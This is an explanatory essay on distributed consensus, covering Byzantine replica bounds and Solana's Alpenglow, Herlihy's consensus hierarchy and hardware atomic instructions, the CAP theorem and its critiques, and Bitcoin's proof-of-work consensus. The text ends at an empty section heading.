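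Take *f* = 2, for which PBFT needs seven replicas, and suppose a fast protocol has eight and decides with six votes. The leader is faulty and proposes *x* to some replicas and *y* to others. The replicas then replace it. Its signatures on both proposals prove that it is faulty, so the new leader ignores it and collects reports from the other seven. Only one of these can be faulty, so the new leader can count on six reports but can't safely wait for a seventh. Suppose three replicas say that they voted for *x* and three say *y*. There are two possibilities:

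- The silent replica decided *x*, with votes from itself, the three that report *x*, the old leader, and a liar that now reports *y*.
- The silent replica decided *y*, with votes from itself, the three that report *y*, the old leader, and a liar that now reports *x*.

The new leader has the same information in both cases, so any rule it follows will be wrong in one of them. A ninth replica solves the problem. A decision now needs seven votes, at least five of which are honest. At most one of those five can be missing from the new leader's seven reports, so at least four of the reports contain the decided value. The same counting argument for any *f* gives a minimum of 5*f* − 1 replicas. For one fault this is still four, but a large system can tolerate faults in only about a fifth of its replicas instead of nearly a third.

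The Solana blockchain is making this trade. Its validators, the machines that run the protocol, vote in proportion to the tokens they hold as stake. Under a new protocol, Alpenglow, validators can finalize a block of transactions after one round if those with 80 per cent of the stake vote for it, or after two rounds with 60 per cent. In return, Alpenglow's designers assume that less than 20 per cent of the stake is Byzantine, although they allow for another 20 per cent to crash.

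Validators approved the change in September 2025 with 98.27 per cent of the vote, according to Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain nodes. Chainstack gave the second half of 2026 as the target for the main network. Helius, another infrastructure company, reports that a test cluster of roughly 100 validators around the world had been running Alpenglow since May 2026. SolanaFloor's *Solana's Alpenglow Logs 100x Finality Gain in First Community Cluster Test* reports that the time to finalize a transaction fell from 12.8 seconds to under 150 milliseconds in an early test. This compares Alpenglow with Solana's previous protocol as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from accepting a lower fault bound.

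### Real faults and shared faults

Byzantine faults also occur without an attacker. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) described failures observed in real systems in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, and wrote that there were still many misconceptions about the nature and reality of these faults. Lamport and colleagues had already explained how an ordinary electrical fault could cause a Byzantine fault. Even if all processors read their input from the same wire, a faulty device can put a marginal signal on it, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The processors then have to exchange what they read, which is the generals' problem again.

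Software can cause such faults too. While running PBFT, Castro and Liskov found a bug that affected replicas differently, and the system kept working correctly.

A more serious objection is that the theorem gives the number of replicas needed to survive *f* faults, but not the probability that more than *f* will occur. Suppose each of four replicas, which together can tolerate one fault, has a 1 per cent chance of failing during some period. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail is about 0.06 per cent. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that a bug in their common software affects all four, the bug is more likely than independent failures to exceed the bound, and adding more replicas with the same software doesn't reduce that risk.

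Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and they acknowledge that PBFT cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas. To make the assumption hold against attackers, they recommend that replicas run different implementations of the service and the operating system, with different passwords and administrators. A 2020 blog review, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, objects that separate implementations are hard to produce and not always effective, because developers tend to make similar mistakes. SIFT's designers instead planned to deal with software errors by proving their programs correct.

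Firedancer, an independently written program for Solana validators, has run on the main network since late 2025. Bitfinex's *Why Solana's Alpenglow Upgrade is More Than Just About Speed* says that a serious bug in the main program, Agave, is now far less likely to take the whole network offline. That depends on how the stake is divided between the programs. A protocol that tolerates faults in less than a third of the stake is guaranteed to survive a bug in one program only if validators with less than a third of the stake run that program. With two programs, at least one must run on half the stake or more, and keeping every program below a third would take at least four.

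## The consensus hierarchy and atomic hardware instructions

Processors inside one computer share memory instead of exchanging messages, but they face much the same problem. A program can pause at any moment, for instance when the operating system gives its processor to another program, and the programs sharing memory with it can't tell how long the pause will last.

Programmers usually protect shared data with a lock. If the program that holds the lock stops, the others are stuck, like databases whose transaction manager has crashed. Herlihy's *Wait-Free Synchronization* (1991) studied how to avoid this waiting. An operation is *wait-free* if every process finishes it in a finite number of its own steps, whatever the others do. A wait-free protocol must therefore work even if all processes but one crash, whereas FLP concerns a single crash.

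Herlihy assumes that shared objects are *linearizable*, meaning that each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its start and its end, even when operations by different processes overlap.

### Consensus numbers

The simplest shared object is a *register*, a memory location that processes can only read and write. Lynch describes a result from about 1981 that shows how weak registers are. To take turns using a resource, *n* processes need at least *n* registers, but a single location is enough if a process can read and change it in one uninterruptible, or *atomic*, step.

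Herlihy found a general way to compare such objects. The *consensus number* of an object is the largest number of processes that can solve wait-free consensus using registers and objects of that kind. If there is no largest number, the consensus number is unbounded.

| Consensus number | Object or instruction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Register | Reads or writes a location |
| 2 | Test-and-set | Sets a location to 1 and returns the old value |
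| 2 | Fetch-and-add | Adds to a location and returns the old value |
| 2 | Queue | Adds an item at the back or removes one from the front |
| 2*m* − 2 | Multiple assignment | Writes to *m* registers at once (*m* at least 2) |
| Unbounded | Compare-and-swap | Writes a new value only if the location contains an expected one, and returns the old value |
| Unbounded | Load-linked/store-conditional | Reads a location, then writes to it only if nobody has written to it since |
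| Unbounded | Queue with "peek" | Also shows the front item without removing it |

An object with consensus number n cannot provide a wait-free implementation of an object with a higher consensus number for more than n processes. For example, suppose three processes could build compare-and-swap out of test-and-set. They could then run the consensus protocol for compare-and-swap, so test-and-set would have a consensus number of at least 3, but its consensus number is 2.

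Small changes to an object can greatly change its place in the hierarchy, as the two kinds of queue show. Aspnes's *The Wait-Free Hierarchy* describes the objects at the top as those where the first write-like operation wins. Theorists are still placing objects in the hierarchy. *The consensus number of a shift register equals its width* (2025) places the shift register, a row of bits that move along one place when a new bit enters.

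### Why registers cannot serve two processes

Suppose two processes, P and Q, could reach wait-free consensus using only registers. If P starts with 0 and Q with 1, both outcomes are possible at first, because either process may run alone and must then decide its own input. The system can't stay bivalent forever, since both processes have to finish. The scheduler can therefore bring it to a state where the next step of either process will settle the decision. Say that a step by P would fix it at 0 and a step by Q would fix it at 1. There are three possibilities:

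- *One of them is about to read.* If P reads a register and then stops, the memory is unchanged. Q, running alone, does exactly what it would have done if P had never moved, and decides 1. But P's step had fixed the decision at 0. The same argument applies if Q is the reader.
- *They are about to write to different registers.* The result is the same whichever goes first, so the decision would have to be both 0 and 1.
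- *They are about to write to the same register.* If Q writes first, P's write replaces Q's value. P then runs alone, can't tell that Q ever wrote, and decides 0. But Q's step had fixed the decision at 1.

Each case leads to a contradiction, so no such protocol exists. The argument resembles the FLP proof, but FLP doesn't imply the result, because operations on registers don't commute as freely as message deliveries do. Herlihy credits other researchers with similar results about registers and presents as new the consequence that registers cannot implement wait-free queues, stacks, lists or any other object with a consensus number above 1.

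### Two processes but not three

Test-and-set is enough to solve consensus for two processes. Each writes its input to its own register and then applies test-and-set to a shared location that starts at 0. The process that gets 0 back was first and decides its own input. The other gets 1, reads the first process's register, and decides the input stored there.

With three processes, one that gets 1 can tell that it lost but not which process won. Herlihy proves that no cleverer protocol can avoid this. Suppose P and Q are about to take decisive steps on the same location, and a third process, R, runs alone afterwards. If P and Q both add to the location, the total is the same in either order. If both use test-and-set or swap, the memory R reads is the same as if only the later one had acted. P and Q can determine the order from the values they got back, but both may have crashed, and R has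 no other way to determine it.

### A protocol for any number

Compare-and-swap solves the problem because a late process can't disturb what the first one wrote. The processes share one location, which starts empty, and each runs these lines:

```
earlier := compare-and-swap(location, EMPTY, my_input)
if earlier = EMPTY then decide my_input
otherwise decide earlier
```

Suppose five processes run this protocol and B is first, with input 1. B finds the location empty, writes 1 and decides 1. When A, C, D and E arrive, the location is no longer empty, so their inputs have no effect and each gets 1 back. The protocol has no loop and no process waits for another, so it works for any number of processes and crashes.

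Herlihy's table doesn't include load-linked/store-conditional, but programmers can use the pair to build compare-and-swap. *"A" Extension for Atomic Instructions*, part of the specification of the open processor architecture RISC-V, includes a short loop that does this. On real hardware, a store-conditional can fail for reasons unrelated to the program, so the loop could run forever. RISC-V therefore requires that some processor eventually succeed in sufficiently short and simple loops. This guarantee is enough for consensus if nothing else writes to that part of memory, because after one success every other process finds a value there and can stop.

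### Building any other object

Herlihy also proved that any object with consensus number *n* is *universal* for *n* processes, meaning that they can use it, with registers, to build a wait-free version of any object with a sequential specification. As with replicas, the processes run consensus on the order of operations, which they record in a shared list. To deposit 50 dollars in a shared account, a process does the following:

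1. It creates a list entry for the deposit and announces it where the others can see it.
2. It finds an entry near the end of the list and runs consensus with the others on which entry comes next.
3. Whichever entry wins, the process fills in the resulting balance and the answer to that request.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until its own entry is in the list.

This alone would not be wait-free, because faster processes might win every time. Herlihy prevents that by giving each process priority in turn. At each position in the list, every process first checks whether the process with priority has an announced operation waiting, and if so proposes that operation instead of its own. An announced operation then enters the list after at most *n* + 1 rounds, even if the process that announced it has crashed.

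The construction proves that a method exists, but its memory use and worst-case running time both grow with the cube of *n*. Herlihy wrote that little was known about practical implementations.

### Compare-and-swap before the theorem

According to the chronology *Synchronization Instructions*, IBM provided test-and-set on its System/360 in 1964 and compare-and-swap on System/370 in 1973. Herlihy's paper appeared eighteen years after that, so it can't be the reason the first processors with compare-and-swap had it, though researchers sometimes write that modern processors have the instruction because of the paper.

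Lynn Wheeler, who worked at IBM, described the origin of compare-and-swap in the online discussion *Revival of pessimistic locking* (2016). A colleague named Charlie, whose initials are CAS, invented it while working on fine-grained locks for the CP-67 operating system. IBM's main operating-system group said that test-and-set was more than sufficient, and the owners of the System/370 architecture wanted uses beyond locking inside an operating system. The inventors supplied examples from multithreaded application programs.

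One such example, in IBM's *4300 Processors Principles of Operation*, is a shared counter. A program reads the counter, computes the new total and uses compare-and-swap to store it. If another program has changed the counter in the meantime, the instruction fails and returns the current value, and the first program tries again. Wheeler recalls that large databases increasingly used the instruction in the 1970s and 1980s. When database companies moved their software to IBM's RS/6000, which lacked it, performance suffered so much that IBM simulated the instruction in the operating system.

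Herlihy's theorem explains what the dispute at IBM was about. Test-and-set is enough for building locks, so the operating-system group was partly right. It is not enough if three or more processes must be able to finish without waiting for one another. People at IBM could see that compare-and-swap was useful without the theorem.

### Reasons that later designers gave

Load-linked/store-conditional also has earlier roots. John Mashey, who led the operating-system group at the processor company MIPS, traces it in *CAS and LL/SC* (2004) to the S-1 computer project at Livermore, citing a 1987 proposal from there. MIPS left synchronization instructions out of its first processor, the R2000, because customers disagreed about every candidate and the designers did not want to support a bad choice forever. They later added load-linked/store-conditional as a minimal way to build most of the operations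 customers wanted. This is close to Herlihy's idea of universality, but Mashey presents it as a response to customers and doesn't mention a proof.

Hardware designers were using the theorem's terms by the mid-1990s. The designers of the SPARC V9 architecture told programmers that compare-and-swap has an infinite consensus number and swap a consensus number of two. Mashey's design notes from 1996 and 1997 refer to Herlihy's levels, but they are mainly about speed. If 256 processors use load-linked/store-conditional on one word, the memory block containing it has to move from cache to cache, and each attempt can take hundreds of cycles. Mashey and his colleagues therefore planned to add fetch-and-add and similar instructions that the memory controllers could carry out themselves. These instructions are at level 2 of the hierarchy. Mashey concluded that the choice of instruction matters less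 than how the processor, the rest of the machine and the software work together.

RISC-V's designers were writing long after 1991, and they regarded universality as a strong argument for supporting compare-and-swap in some form. But load-linked/store-conditional is just as universal, so the hierarchy gave them no reason to prefer either. RISC-V's specification justifies their choice of load-linked/store-conditional on other grounds:

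- Compare-and-swap can't detect that a value has changed from A to B and back to A, which can corrupt a linked list. Store-conditional fails after any write to the location.
- Compare-and-swap needs three inputs (an address, an expected value and a new value), which would have required a new instruction format and a new kind of memory message.
- Many operations need only one load from memory instead of two.

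RISC-V's designers also included fetch-and-add and similar instructions, because these work better with many processors and suit C and C++. RISC-V later added compare-and-swap as an optional extension. *"Zacas" Extension for Atomic Compare-and-Swap (CAS) Instructions* justifies the addition on the grounds of speed, better performance on highly parallel machines, and support for C++.

According to a participant in *Revival of pessimistic locking*, ARM also added compare-and-swap in version 8.1 of its architecture, and IBM did so in version 3.0 of POWER. Both architectures already had load-linked/store-conditional, so the theorem can't explain the change. The theorem fits x86 better. Intel's 8086 had an atomic exchange, a level 2 instruction, and later x86 processors gained compare-and-swap. Even so, software already written for compare-and-swap would have been reason enough to add it.

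The theorem influenced hardware most clearly by showing designers that separate fetch-and-add and test-and-set objects are not enough to support wait-free programs, however cleverly they are used. The NYU Ultracomputer project had built its design around fetch-and-add, and its researchers had conjectured that the instruction was universal, which Herlihy disproved. The evidence suggests that designers choose among instructions at the top level of the hierarchy based on cost, speed and existing software.

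### Weak instructions on the same location

The warning needs qualifying because the hierarchy treats each instruction as belonging to a separate object, while a real processor can apply all its instructions to the same memory location. *A Complexity-Based Hierarchy for Multiprocessor Synchronization* (Ellen, Gelashvili and colleagues, 2016) shows that the hierarchy collapses in that case.

One of their examples uses three instructions: read a number, subtract 1 from it, and multiply it by a given number. The last two return nothing. Objects that support only two of these instructions have consensus number 1, and even combining such objects can't solve consensus for two processes. But a single memory location that supports all three can solve it for any number of processes.

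Five processes can agree on 0 or 1 using a shared memory location that starts at 1. A process with input 0 subtracts 1, and a process with input 1 multiplies by 5. Each then reads the location and decides 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. If the first operation is a subtraction, the number becomes 0, and no later subtraction or multiplication can make it positive. If the first operation is a multiplication, the number becomes 5, and the other four processes can bring it down to 1 at the lowest. Whether the number is positive therefore depends only on the first operation, so all five processes decide the same value.

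Because *n* multiplications by *n* produce *n*ⁿ, a signed 64-bit word limits the example to 15 processes. But the result shows that a machine doesn't need an instruction with an unbounded consensus number to solve consensus among any number of processes. Ellen and colleagues also found that fetch-and-add by 2 and a slightly strengthened test-and-set, each with consensus number 2, can together do this when applied to the same memory location.

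One proposal ranks instructions by how many memory locations *n* processes need to reach consensus, if a process only has to decide when it runs alone for long enough. The processes need *n* locations if they can only read and write, but just one if they can use compare-and-swap or fetch-and-add, so those two instructions rank equally on this measure.

Randomness also collapses the hierarchy. Herlihy pointed out that registers become universal if processes may toss coins and only the expected number of steps must be finite.

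### Lock-free programs in practice

Most commercial code that avoids locks is *lock-free* but not wait-free, which means that some process always completes its operation, though a particular one may keep failing. In IBM's counter, for example, a program's compare-and-swap fails only if another program has changed the counter, so the system as a whole makes progress, but one program could retry forever. Making such code wait-free usually requires processes to help one another, as in the universal construction, which makes programs slower and more complicated.

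Alistarh, Censor-Hillel and Shavit (2013), in *Are Lock-Free Concurrent Algorithms Practically Wait-Free?*, explain why programmers rarely need to do this. Herlihy's proofs let an adversary choose which process moves next. Alistarh and colleagues instead assume that, at every step, each working process has a fixed minimum probability above zero of being next. Under this assumption, if a lock-free algorithm limits how long the system can go without completing an operation, every process finishes with probability 1, because it eventually gets enough consecutive steps to finish undisturbed.

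That argument alone would allow very long waits. Alistarh and colleagues therefore analyzed programs that, like the counter, read the current state, compute a new one and try to install it with compare-and-swap. If every process is equally likely to take the next step, the average number of steps between one completed operation and the next grows only with the square root of the number of processes. Going from 4 processes to 16 roughly doubles that average. Each process completes an equal share of the operations in the long run, so none starves.

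They claim only that their measurements make uniform random choice a reasonable approximation of real schedulers over long runs. A system with a hard deadline may still need a wait-free algorithm, since an average doesn't limit the worst case. The result also doesn't make compare-and-swap unnecessary, because the programs they analyzed depend on it and Herlihy's impossibility proofs apply to deterministic lock-free implementations as well as wait-free ones.

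## The CAP theorem and "pick two of three"

A register, which processes can only read and write, is among the weakest objects in Herlihy's hierarchy. Yet when servers in different places hold copies of a register and the network between them fails, they can't make even this object both consistent and available. In a 2000 talk, Eric Brewer, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded the search company Inktomi, conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Engineers call this the CAP theorem and often shorten it to "pick two of three".

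### Definitions and proof

In 2002, Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about a single replicated register. They define the three terms as follows:

- *Consistency* is linearizability. The copies behave like one copy, so a read that begins after a write has finished must return the written value or a later one.
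- *Availability* means that every request to a non-failing server eventually gets a response.
- *Partition tolerance* means keeping both guarantees even when the servers split into groups and the network loses every message between the groups.

The theorem is:

*In an asynchronous network that may lose messages, no protocol for a replicated register guarantees both availability and linearizability in every execution.*

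Suppose a protocol guaranteed both linearizability and availability. Two servers, East and West, each store the number 100, and the network loses all messages between them. A client writes 150 at East. East must respond, so the write finishes even though West has received no message about it. Another client then reads at West, which must also respond. West has received exactly what it would have received if nobody had written anything, and in that case it would have to return 100. It therefore returns 100 here too, after the write of 150 has finished, which violates linearizability.

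The proof relies on lost messages, whereas FLP concerns agreement in a network that delivers every message.

Gilbert and Lynch show that even a weaker guarantee is impossible in an asynchronous network. No protocol can always respond and also be consistent whenever the network loses no messages. West may give its out-of-date answer while messages are delayed. If they all arrive later, the network has lost nothing, but the answer was still wrong.

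Clocks help with this weaker goal. If every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives, West can ask East for the current value and treat a time-out as proof that the network has lost a message, so it needs to return an old value only in that case. (Gilbert and Lynch call this model partially synchronous, but unlike the models of Dwork and colleagues, it has a known time limit from the start.) The original theorem still holds with clocks, because even when West knows that East is unreachable, it can't find out what East has stored.

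### Problems with the slogan

"Pick two" is misleading because it suggests that designers can choose among CA, CP and AP systems, when they can't choose whether a cable breaks. Gilbert and Lynch encouraged this reading by concluding that any two of the properties are achievable, and they gave systems on local networks as their example of CA. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, points out that partition tolerance is an assumption about the network, while consistency and availability are properties of a protocol. The designers of a "CA" database have assumed that partitions never happen, so when one does, the database may stop responding, even after the network recovers, or delete data. In *You Can't Sacrifice Partition Tolerance*, Coda Hale complained that developers who called their databases CA did not understand the theorem.

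The word "available" also causes confusion. In ordinary use, a service is available if it answers nearly all requests promptly. The theorem's definition sets no time limit, so an answer that takes a week still counts, but it requires every working server to answer, so a single one that can't makes the whole system unavailable. Brooker (2024), in *Let’s Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities*, gives the example of seven clients, six of which can reach a majority of the replicas during a partition. Those six can read and write with full consistency. Most engineers would call the system available, but under the formal definition it isn't, and neither is Paxos or Raft.

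"Consistent" has several meanings too. Database specialists call a transaction consistent if it preserves the database's rules, such as a ban on duplicate customer numbers. Linearizability concerns only operations on a single object. A system that isn't linearizable may still provide one of many useful weaker guarantees.

Many systems are neither consistent nor available in the theorem's sense. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2016), a blog post about Kleppmann's paper, gives the common example of a database that copies writes from a primary machine to a secondary, from which clients sometimes read. Those reads may return old data, so the database isn't linearizable. If only the primary accepts writes, a client that can reach only the secondary can't write, so the database isn't available either.

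Kleppmann also noted that the definition of availability sets no time limit, so a server can satisfy it by waiting for the partition to end. The proof therefore works only if a partition may last forever. But a permanent partition rules out even *eventual consistency*, the much weaker guarantee that all copies will converge once clients stop writing and the servers have communicated enough. Taken literally, then, the main theorem doesn't justify people's inference that weakly consistent databases can achieve something linearizable ones can't.

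To recover the difference between eventual consistency and linearizability, Kleppmann considers only executions in which every message eventually arrives, though the servers can't know this in advance. An algorithm whose operations must finish even if messages never arrive can provide eventual consistency in these executions, but not linearizability. This is close to Gilbert and Lynch's result about networks that lose no messages. Kleppmann accepts it as the key result of CAP but doesn't find it very interesting.

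### A one-minute partition

In 2012, Brewer wrote that the slogan had always been misleading, and that its purpose had been to persuade designers to consider a wider range of systems. Partitions are rare, so designers have little reason to give up consistency or availability the rest of the time. During a partition, they can choose between the two separately for each operation.

Suppose an online shop keeps copies of its data on two servers, East and West, and the link between them fails from 12:00 to 12:01. A customer's basket contains a book. During the failure, she adds a lamp on her laptop, which is connected to East, and a mug on her phone, which is connected to West. Both servers accept the additions, since refusing might lose a sale. When the link returns, they combine the two baskets into one with a book, a lamp and a mug. If she had removed the book at West, combining the baskets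 would have brought it back, as could happen with Amazon's basket. The servers can prevent this by recording deletions as well as additions.

The customer and her husband also share a bank account containing 100 dollars. During the same minute, she tries to withdraw 80 dollars through East and he tries to withdraw 80 through West. Each server's record shows enough money, but if both pay, the balance falls to −60. The servers can calculate the correct balance at 12:01, but they can't take back the cash.

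| Operation | During the partition | At 12:01 |
|---|---|---|
| Add an item to the basket | Both servers accept | They combine the baskets |
| Deposit money | Both servers accept | They add both deposits |
| Withdraw money, strict rule | Only East pays; West refuses | West copies East's balance |
| Withdraw money, with a limit | Both pay small amounts | The bank deals with any overdraft |
| Charge a card for an order | Both record the order | The shop removes duplicates and charges the card |

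Brewer explained that cash machines usually favour availability over the strict rule because it brings in more revenue. A machine that loses contact with the bank still pays out up to a limit, for instance 200 dollars, and the bank charges a fee if the account is overdrawn. The bank could avoid overdrafts by letting each server pay out at most 50 of the 100 dollars, but then a customer could not withdraw 80 dollars from East even if nobody used West.

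In practice, a program makes this choice when a time-out expires. It can cancel the operation, which reduces availability, or go ahead and risk inconsistency. Retrying only postpones the choice. A program with a short time-out will sometimes treat a slow network as a partition.

Brewer proposed that systems detect partitions explicitly, restrict risky operations during a partition, and afterwards merge the data and compensate for mistakes. To do this, designers have to list the rules the data must obey, such as "no balance below zero", and work out which operations could break each rule. Designers who choose availability can easily overlook this work, because in a consistent system such rules tend to hold even if nobody has written them down.

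### The cost of consistency in normal operation

Daniel Abadi, a database researcher then at Yale, objected in 2012 that CAP couldn't explain why so many new databases returned out-of-date values when their networks were working. Amazon's Dynamo and Facebook's Cassandra did this by default, although the theorem allows full consistency and availability whenever there is no partition. Abadi's explanation was that these databases gave up consistency for speed, because they served web pages to waiting customers and an extra delay of 100 milliseconds can make a customer much less likely to return.

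Suppose a database keeps three copies of each item. If writes and reads each use a quorum of two, every read reaches a copy with the latest completed write. A read that consults only one copy is faster but may miss that write. Abadi cited an experiment with Cassandra in which the difference in delay could be a factor of four or more. (Quorums still need further rules to achieve full linearizability.)

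His clearest evidence was Yahoo's PNUTS database. In normal operation, it returned possibly outdated values from nearby copies, but if a partition cut off the machine in charge of an item, it refused updates to that item. If its designers had allowed outdated reads because they were worried about partitions, they would probably have put availability first during a partition.

Abadi proposed replacing CAP with PACELC, pronounced "pass-elk". If there is a *partition*, a system trades *availability* against *consistency*; *else*, it trades *latency*, meaning delay, against *consistency*. He classified the default settings of several databases at the time:

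| | Favours consistency normally | Favours low latency normally |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours consistency in a partition** | VoltDB, Megastore | PNUTS |
| **Favours availability in a partition** | MongoDB | Dynamo, Cassandra, Riak |

The labels are still rough. MongoDB is classed here as favouring availability, but its servers on the smaller side of a partition aren't available by CAP's definition.

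Kleppmann went further and proposed to drop the labels and describe how long each operation takes as a function of the network delay, *d*. Earlier theorems had established the shortest times possible at several levels of consistency:

| Guarantee | Time for a write | Time for a read |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Grows with *d* | Grows with *d* |
| Sequential consistency | Grows with *d* | Independent of *d* |
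| Causal consistency | Independent of *d* | Independent of *d* |

Under *sequential consistency*, all clients see operations in the same order. This order keeps each client's own operations in the order it issued them, but may differ from the order in real time. A designer can make either reads or writes fast, but the time for a read plus the time for a write must be at least *d*. Under *causal consistency*, clients see an operation only after any others that could have influenced it, but may see unrelated operations in different orders. Causal consistency lets every operation finish without waiting for the network, and no stronger guarantee does.

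This approach treats a partition as a very long delay. If servers keep resending lost messages, a one-minute partition raises *d* to as much as a minute. An operation that depends on *d* may take that long, while one that doesn't is unaffected. Availability becomes measurable, for example as the proportion of requests answered within 500 milliseconds. Kleppmann presented the framework as a first draft. To apply it, a designer must know which delay matters. A protocol that waits for a majority of replicas depends only on the fastest majority, so a partition that cuts off the others doesn't slow it.

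### Spanner and the cloud

Google's Spanner is a globally distributed database that doesn't guarantee availability but is rarely unavailable in practice. It divides data into groups and replicates each group with Paxos. Transactions that involve several groups use two-phase commit, but each participant is a whole Paxos group, so the loss of one machine doesn't leave the other participants waiting. Spanner is CP because updates to a group stop if a partition prevents it from assembling a majority.

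Brewer, by then a vice president at Google, reported in 2017 that Spanner was available more than 99.999 per cent of the time inside the company, which means at most about five minutes of downtime a year. The lock service Chubby, which makes the same choice, averaged 99.99958 per cent, counting only outages of at least 30 seconds. Chubby was so reliable that from 2009 its operators caused outages on purpose to find out which other services depended on it.

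Only 7.6 per cent of Spanner's incidents involved the network, and none of these caused a large outage. User mistakes such as overload and misconfiguration accounted for 52.5 per cent. The two biggest outages came from software bugs that hit every replica of a database at once. Brewer concluded that Spanner's users could treat it as "effectively CA".

These are Google's figures for its own product, and Brewer acknowledged a bias. They also depend on unusual resources. Spanner's traffic travels on Google's private network, and each data center typically has at least three independent fiber connections to it. Brewer attributed Spanner's availability mainly to this network and to years of operational improvements, rather than to the precisely synchronized clocks it is also known for. Spanner still has the delay that Abadi described, since a consistent update across continents can take tens of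 milliseconds or more.

Brooker argues that ordinary cloud services can achieve much the same result by redirecting their clients. During a partition, a load balancer or DNS sends all seven clients in his example to the side with a majority of replicas, and most of them don't detect the partition. This works only if the clients can still reach that side, so it doesn't help a phone in a lift or a sensor without a signal. Such devices must either accept changes and merge them later or refuse them. Brooker suspects that the engineers who build for them rarely discuss CAP because they take the choice for granted.

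Brooker therefore asks experienced engineers not to begin with CAP when they teach. He would start with how many copies of the data to keep and where, which trades durability against delay, or with one of the impossibility results in Lynch's survey. He accepts that the theorem is correct and systems must handle partitions, but he thinks other trade-offs matter more to most cloud engineers. In *CAP is Good, Actually*, Jaffray (2024) thinks that people who present CAP as a deep truth and people who dismiss it as unrealistic both miss the point.

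### The slogan's influence and Jepsen's tests

The slogan did help designers, many of whom had treated strong consistency as a requirement for any database. It gave them a short way to explain why a shopping basket might accept conflicting changes. In *NewSQL database systems are failing to guarantee consistency, and I blame Spanner* (2018), Abadi describes how the theorem split database architects into two camps, with the "NoSQL" camp putting availability first. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023), a tutorial on data structures whose copies can always be merged, still uses the slogan's vocabulary, dividing systems into AP and CP.

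It also made weak guarantees easier to excuse. *The CAP theorem*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, describes the usual mistake as reasoning that a system must be available, "so consistency has to go". The theorem requires giving up consistency only during a partition, and only if every working server must answer. In a 2010 post for Communications of the ACM, database researcher Michael Stonebraker warned against giving up consistency so quickly, because CAP doesn't apply to many real errors.

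Tests of actual databases show that their guarantees often fail for other reasons. Since 2013, Kyle Kingsbury's testing project, Jepsen, has analyzed more than two dozen databases, queues and coordination services. Its tests run the real software on a cluster, send it random operations, and disrupt the network, clocks and machines. A program then checks whether the recorded results fit the guarantees. These tests can expose errors but can't prove there are none.

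Some of the violations occurred without a partition, so CAP can't excuse them. Jepsen (2026) reported in March that MariaDB Galera Cluster allowed "lost updates" even without faults. For example, two clients could each read a balance of 100 and add 50, leaving 150 instead of 200. This violated the isolation level the database claimed to provide. In 2025, Jepsen found that healthy clusters of Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL gave slightly weaker guarantees than PostgreSQL normally does at the same setting. In 2024, an early version of the streaming system Bufstream lost acknowledged writes in healthy clusters, a bug its developers soon fixed.

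Others involved the trade-off between durability and delay that Brooker would teach first. By default, the messaging system NATS acknowledged messages before writing them to disk, which it did only every two minutes. It could therefore lose acknowledged messages after a single power failure combined with a partition or paused processes.

Vendors do not always know their claims are wrong. ScyllaDB (2020) had run its own Jepsen tests and expected to pass "with flying colors", but the result surprised it. But strong guarantees are achievable. In *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, Kingsbury (2025) found only two safety problems, one of them minor, in a database for financial transactions, and reported that the database could survive damage to every replica's files.

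Jepsen's sample isn't random, and vendors pay for some of the analyses, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of all databases violate their stated guarantees. The analyses also don't show that the slogan caused the failures, many of which were ordinary bugs. But they do show that a label such as "CP" is poor evidence of what a database will do, even when its network is working.

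## Nakamoto consensus and open participation

Paxos, PBFT and Spanner all depend on a list of the machines that take part. They need it to form quorums, because nobody can count a majority or two-thirds of an unknown number. A company that owns its servers can easily supply the list. In *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008), a message to a cryptography mailing list, a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced a payment system that needs no list of machines. The message described electronic cash with no mint or other trusted party, whose users could remain anonymous.

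### Voting without a list of voters

Nakamoto's paper *Bitcoin* (2008) defines a coin as a chain of signatures. Each owner passes the coin on by signing it over to the next. The signature proves that the owner agreed to the payment, but she may have already signed the same coin over to somebody else. A central mint could check for this. Without a mint, everyone must know about all payments and agree on which came first. Bitcoin therefore has to solve the same ordering problem as Paxos, but among strangers.

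Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, separate three difficulties of such open, or *permissionless*, systems:

- Nobody knows in advance who will take part, or how many.
- Participants may start or stop at any time.
- One participant may pose as any number of others, which is known as a *Sybil attack*.

Researchers have proved that no protocol can reach agreement despite Sybil attacks unless it ties influence to some scarce resource. Otherwise, a Byzantine participant could simulate as many honest ones as it liked. Nakamoto rejected giving each internet address a vote because some people can obtain many addresses. Bitcoin ties influence to computing power instead.

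### Proof of work and the longest chain

Bitcoin's participants record payments in *blocks*. To add a block, a participant, called a *miner*, must provide *proof of work* by solving a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. The miner combines the new payments, the hash of the previous block and an arbitrary number, and computes the hash of the whole. If the hash doesn't begin with enough zero bits, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Twenty zero bits take about a million attempts on average, and each further bit doubles the work, but anyone can check a solution by computing one hash.

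A miner's chance of finding the next block depends on how many hashes it can compute per second, so splitting one computer into a thousand identities doesn't improve it. The software adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes on average.

The network then works as follows:

1. A person who wants to pay broadcasts the payment.
2. Each miner collects new payments into a block and searches for a solution.
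3. The miner that finds one broadcasts the block, and earns new coins and fees.
4. The other miners check the solution and make sure that no payment spends a coin twice. They accept the block by starting work on one that follows it.

Each block contains the previous block's hash, so anyone who alters an old payment must redo the work for its block and every later block.

Sometimes two miners find a block at almost the same time. Every other miner works on the block it received first and keeps a copy of the second. The tie ends when a miner extends one of the branches, because miners always switch to the longest chain, meaning the one that took the most work. A payment that appears only in the abandoned branch is no longer on the record, although miners can include it in a later block. Recipients therefore wait for several more blocks, called confirmations, before they rely on a payment.

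### The probability of a reversal

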